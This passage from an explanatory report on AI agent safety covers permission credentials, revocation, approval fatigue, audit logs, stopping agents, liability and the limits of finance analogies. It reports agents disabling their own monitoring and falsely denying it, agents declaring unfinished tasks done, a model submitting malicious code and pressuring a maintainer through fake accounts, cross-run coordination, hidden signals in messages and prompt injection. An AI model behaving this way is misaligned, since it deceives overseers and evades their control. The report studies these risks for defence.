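If a malicious web page later tricks the agent, the agent still cannot open the financial records. The translation is the weak point, because the user may overlook a folder on the wrong list. South and colleagues also warn that an attacker who can influence the model at that stage might obtain a rule that allows too much access.

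Once the rule exists, cryptography can stop agents from expanding the permission it grants as they delegate work. Suppose the manufacturer allows its purchasing agent to spend $10,000, and that agent authorizes a freight agent to spend up to $500. The freight agent can pass on permission to spend $300 but not $800, because each new credential can only narrow the one before it. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) notes that a model may still choose how much permission to pass on. If the purchasing agent unwisely gives the freight agent permission to spend the full $10,000, every credential will still be valid.

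The same survey describes a system called Bounded Agents, which also keeps a history of each session and can reject a forbidden combination of actions even when each action would be allowed on its own. For example, a company could let an agent read customer files and send email, but block any email to an outsider after the agent has read a file.

In all these schemes, the credentials only specify the limits, and the service that holds the money or the data has to enforce them. If another company runs that service, the user depends on that company's software to enforce the limits. A service that relies on its own broad permissions instead of the user's narrower ones becomes a confused deputy.

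### Expiry and revocation

Short-lived credentials reduce the harm a thief can do, but they don't stop the thief immediately. Suppose the purchasing agent's certificate is valid from 10:00 to 11:00, and at 10:05 the manufacturer discovers that someone has taken over the agent. In the design by Budzyn and colleagues, revoking the agent's identity prevents the next renewal. To refuse the agent before 11:00, the other side has to look up its status in a shared register when it checks the certificate. This lookup delays every new connection, and the companies have to decide in advance what to do if the register is unavailable.

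Revocation is more complicated when several people share an agent. VERA, another system in the survey on access control, treats permissions as a network of links. If both the purchasing and the returns departments authorise the freight agent and purchasing then withdraws its permission, the agent keeps its access through returns. That is sensible when one department has finished its work, but if the manufacturer suspects the freight agent itself, it has to remove every link.

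### Human approval and approval fatigue

A protocol can refuse a payment until a particular person's device has signed it, but it can't make the person read the details.

Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions in a week and two of them are harmful. If the user has to approve each one, 998 of the requests are unnecessary, and the user soon learns to expect that. A filter that catches both harmful actions and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest would cut the number of requests to about 52, of which about 50 would still be false alarms.

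South and colleagues call the result "prompt fatigue", in which people grant permission without a proper review. There is little measured evidence of this from AI agents. According to theorydelta, Anthropic studied millions of sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code, up to January 2026 and found that users with at least 750 sessions approved the agent's actions automatically more than 40 per cent of the time.

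This shows that many experienced users stop reviewing each action in advance, but not why. They may be tired of the requests, or they may have learned which jobs can safely run without step-by-step approval and prefer to check the finished code. The figure also doesn't show whether automatic approval led to more harm. Trading offers more direct evidence, though only from a single incident. A Citigroup trader clicked through a window with 711 warnings and released orders worth 196 billion dollars.

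Asking less often is probably the best remedy. South and colleagues suggest that fixed rules decide the common cases and that the system ask a person only about actions the rules neither allow nor forbid. Someone still has to write those rules, and they can bring back the flood of requests if they leave too many actions undecided, or let a dangerous action through unseen if they allow too much. Chan and colleagues raise the possibility of a trusted automated reviewer, which doesn't get bored. But running a capable reviewer on every action costs money, and a cheaper one may miss more.

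They also doubt the market will provide enough oversight, because an AI company that earns money from purchases or advertising has a reason not to give users a simple way to limit either.

### Records of what happened and explanations of why

Signed messages and receipts can prove what an agent sent and what the other side received, but finding out why the agent placed a mistaken order requires other evidence.

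Budzyn and colleagues distinguish logs of an agent's instructions, messages and tool use from logs of what the computer did, such as opening a file or connecting to an address. An alert from the computer's log may show that the agent copied a customer database, but it can't show whether the user asked for this, a malicious document caused it or the model made a mistake. To help identify the cause, a tool called AgentSight captures the text that passes between an agent and its model and matches it to the actions that follow. The combined log can show which text came before an action, but this is strong evidence of the cause rather than proof.

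An agent's own explanation of its actions is weaker evidence than a record of them. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two cases, reported by OpenAI in October 2026, in which agents took routine coding instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI had no satisfying explanation of the behaviour. A record of the code change can show that an agent removed the monitor even if the agent denies it, provided that the agent can't edit the record.

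*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* found severe cases of agents weakening monitoring or review without permission in 1.9 per cent of the coding sessions in a public collection, one of its data sources. The figure depends on what the researchers counted as severe, but agents now write a large share of all software, so even a low rate could mean many incidents.

Companies also can't assume that their AI supplier keeps the evidence. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for developers, warns that the monitoring alerts are not a complete audit history. An alert may give no reason, or only a general category rather than a transcript. The guide tells developers to keep their own records of requests and tool use.

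### Stopping an agent and undoing its work

The same guide shows that stopping an agent takes several steps after the decision to stop it. OpenAI's monitor reviews a model's reasoning and actions while the agent works, so a harmful action may be complete before the monitor reacts. The monitor can block the conversation for some types of request but can only send an alert for others, and one older interface has no such monitoring. An alert that OpenAI has registered a block doesn't confirm that the agent has stopped. The developer's own program still has to stop carrying out the agent's actions, and someone has to check what the agent has already changed.

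A protocol can help stop agents by defining a shared stop message and requiring every recipient to report what is still running. But if the purchasing agent has handed a task to a supplier's agent, only the supplier can stop that task. The manufacturer needs controls outside its own agent, similar to a broker's kill switch, such as revoking the agent's credentials and cancelling its open orders.

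Services can also protect themselves. Chan and colleagues propose separate channels for agents, so that a website hit by a spreading malicious message could block agents for an hour and keep serving people. This works only if most agents use the agent channel. An agent that can operate an ordinary web page may have little reason to use that channel unless it is faster or allows more requests.

Chan and colleagues also propose rollbacks, which undo or void what an agent has done. For example, two companies could agree to void a sale if an independent monitor finds that one company's agent tricked the other's. Merchants may resist, since they can't plan their stock if buyers may cancel at any time. Easy rollbacks could also make users and developers careless, because someone else would bear much of the loss from their mistakes. Chan and colleagues suggest treating this as an insurance problem,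 with premiums and deductibles for those who want the protection. Rollbacks also can't undo some harms, such as an injury caused by a robot.

### Assigning responsibility

Identity binding can lead an investigator to a person or company, but whether that party must pay is a legal question. A Canadian tribunal, for example, held Air Canada responsible for what its chatbot had told a customer, although the airline argued that it wasn't liable. South and colleagues look to the law of agency, which governs people who act for others. Under its doctrine of apparent authority, a company may have to honour a deal that its representative had no permission to make, if the representative reasonably appeared to have it. A delegation token would reduce this guesswork by letting the other side check the permission.

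That case involved one company and one chatbot. Srinivasan (2026) argues that the liability rules now being developed still assume a single agent, while one company's agent may split up a request and pass the parts to specialised agents from other companies. If a delivery goes wrong after four of these agents have handled it, each company may have kept to its own permissions.

*Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) proposes a way to trace an unidentified agent to its operator without registering all agents in advance. An investigator places distinctive text, called a canary, where the agent will read it, and the AI company searches its own traffic for that text. In the study's tests, simple canaries worked almost perfectly when the operator wasn't trying to hide. For operators who were trying to hide, the researchers used canaries that depend on meaning rather than exact wording, so removing them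 also damaged the agent's work. The method needs the AI company's cooperation, and it can't easily trace an agent that someone runs on their own computer.

Responsibility can also get lost within a team of agents working for a single user. *Aligning AI Teams* (2026) compared teams with single agents on software and consulting tasks. The teams acted less safely, even though developers had trained every member to behave well. Much of the difference came from diffusion of responsibility, the term psychologists use when bystanders each leave it to someone else to help. Agents in teams did less checking and were more likely to ignore problems or pass them on. Naming one agent as safety lead reliably helped, as did having a coordinator publish a safety specification. Letting the agents talk in a group or criticise each other's work did not reliably help.

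A protocol could apply this result with a field that names who is responsible for the safety of each task. The study's agents were cooperating, however, so it offers less guidance on agents from companies with competing interests. The field is also of little use if the agent it names cannot stop the work.

### Truthfulness and sound judgement

A signed statement can still be false, although the signature makes it easier to trace. The study of coding sessions found severe overselling, such as agents declaring incomplete tasks done or concealing errors, in 1.8 per cent of the public sessions.

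The receiver can sometimes test the claim itself. Chan and colleagues give the example of a customer who knows little about a programming agent but can run the code it delivers. For claims that are harder to test, they suggest that outside bodies certify agents, but they urge caution because TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often did no checking. One study found that sites with its seal were less trustworthy than sites without it, perhaps because dishonest companies had the most to gain from a seal.

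Judgement is harder still to certify. In an example from South and colleagues, a doctor uses a text-only agent to help with a diagnosis. The patient's file includes a specialist's video, which the agent can't process. The agent notes that it did not use all the information, but the doctor overlooks the note, and the treatment may be wrong. A protocol could help by having the agent's credentials list its limitations, so that the hospital's system could flag the video for a person to review. But no credential will reveal the mistake if the agent reads the whole file and misinterprets it.

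### Hidden aims, collusion and other channels

An agent with a harmful aim can send the same message as an agent without one, at least until it acts on the aim. Its stated reasons don't settle whether its aim is harmful either, as a serious incident in July 2026 showed. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that during a security test, a model called Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The institute found no real-world harm.

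Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, then reran the scenario in simulation. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated people, and its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies. They warn that invalid justifications could make monitoring harder, since a monitor that reads the model's reasoning may accept them.

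The incident also shows the limits of a rule that covers only one channel. The model could reach the maintainer without MCP or A2A because anyone can open an account on a public code site. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* adds that copies of the model used public code repositories to coordinate with agents in other test runs, and used accounts that other agents had created. The site could correctly check each account's login without identifying who was using it.

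Agents can also collude through messages that every protocol allows. Suppose two suppliers' agents can see each other's published prices, and both gradually raise the price of a bracket from 20 to 22 dollars. Each quote is valid, and no message contains an agreement. Chan and colleagues point out that better cooperation between agents may harm people outside the group, in this case the manufacturer.

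Agents can also hide signals in ordinary messages. If an agent can choose between two equally natural wordings at 20 points in a long message, its choices can encode any of 2²⁰ (more than a million) secret messages. Chan and colleagues list detecting such signals as an open question. A protocol could leave far less room for them by replacing free text with fixed fields, but even a price can carry a signal in its last digits.

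### Three views of where safety should come from

Some researchers emphasize protocols and shared systems. Chan and colleagues compare an agent to a driver. Training makes drivers safer, but roads also need traffic lights, roundabouts and speed cameras, which work on good and bad drivers alike. Similarly, a bank can enforce a spending limit without knowing which model an agent runs on or how well its developer trained it. South and colleagues make a similar case for resource limits, which still hold when someone has tricked the model. Shared systems could also give careless developers a reason to add certain safeguards if agents refused to deal with others that lacked them, much as browsers warn about websites without HTTPS.

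Adoption is the main difficulty. A safeguard that depends on both sides does little until many companies use it, and about 40 per cent of the MCP servers that Zhou and colleagues measured had no authentication. The companies that write a protocol may also shape it in their own interest. Chan and colleagues suggest that a company that makes its money from advertising might prefer a protocol that makes adverts hard to block. They do not present shared systems as a replacement for safer models.

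Official work on standards mostly follows this approach. In February 2026, NIST began an AI Agent Standards Initiative, and its cybersecurity centre published a concept paper on how organisations could use existing standards such as OAuth to identify and authorise agents. The Australian government commissioned *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a framework for agents that work across organisations. NIST's standards are generally voluntary for private companies, so they face the same adoption problem.

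The argument for building safety into agents and their hosts, the systems that run them, is that the host has more information. It can see the user's original request, everything the agent has read and every tool it uses, while a shop or a bank sees one message. OpenAI reports that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long jobs, and that training them on this kept them within the user's wishes for longer. OpenAI also built tests from real failures and added a monitor that follows a whole session, not just single actions, and can pause it. The host can also block routes that no agent protocol covers. After its own incident, UK AISI concluded that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

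But outsiders can't easily verify any of this. A shop doesn't choose its customers' agents, and Chan and colleagues note that no intermediary can monitor an agent that someone runs on their own machine. OpenAI's October cases show that an agent may weaken the host's monitoring if it has permission to change the code. Training each agent well may not be enough either, since the unsafe teams in *Aligning AI Teams* were made up of individually trained agents.

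A third approach relies on supervised institutions that have to pay for failures. A regulator doesn't need to know the right control for every system if it can make a capable company responsible for the outcome, as the SEC did with brokers. Contract law can create a similar incentive. South and colleagues point to the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which 49 US states have adopted. If two parties agree on a procedure for detecting errors and one skips it, the other may be able to avoid the consequences of an error that the procedure would have caught. For example, a company that ignored an agreed confirmation step could lose the sale.

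But liability works mainly after the harm, and only against someone the victim can find and who can pay. It is weak against an anonymous agent, and the four companies in Srinivasan's chain could spend years arguing over who was at fault. Supervision can also become a formality, like the certificate that Knight Capital's chief executive signed a few months before the firm's loss.

The best mixture depends on what an agent can reach. For payments, enforced limits combined with liability look strongest, because a bank or wallet already stands between the agent and the money, can refuse a transaction and can afford to bear a loss. An agent that writes to strangers or publishes code often has no such intermediary. Safety then has to depend mainly on the host's controls, since only the host can cover every channel.

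### Where the comparison with finance fails

Swift knows its members and can report them to their supervisors. A broker knows its customers, and AS2 partners usually sign a contract before the first order. An agent, however, may deal with a stranger it found a second earlier. Platforms could provide some of the missing trust by verifying the people behind agents, as ride-hailing companies do with drivers. But Chan and colleagues warn that compulsory identification would also discourage whistleblowers and others with good reasons to stay anonymous.

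Messages between agents often lack fixed types as well. A program can compare an EDI order for 500 brackets with a limit of 500 because the quantity is always in the same place. A single sentence in ordinary language might set the quantity, change the delivery address and include text meant to manipulate the reader. Chan and colleagues describe a proposal for recovering some of the precision of fixed formats, in which agents first use ordinary language to agree on a structured format and then use it for the rest of their dealings. This suits repeated orders better than the single unusual requests for which agents are most useful.

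Finance also has more ways to reverse a mistake. Exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades after the flash crash, and banks can reverse card payments. Reversal has limits even in finance, as Bangladesh Bank found when its money reached the casinos. An agent's mistake may not involve money. If an agent emails a confidential file to the wrong person, the recipient can delete the message but may still remember what they read.

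AI agents can also fail differently from the automated senders used in finance. Knight's router sent millions of unwanted orders, but it never tried another way to reach the market when a check blocked it. The controls on automated trading mostly had to contain programs of that kind, while banks assumed that only people would look for ways around the rules. An AI agent that is refused may try another tool, account or agent, sometimes just to finish the job. Its operator therefore has to plan for a sender that is as fast as Knight's router and has some of the resourcefulness of the thieves who broke into Bangladesh Bank's network.
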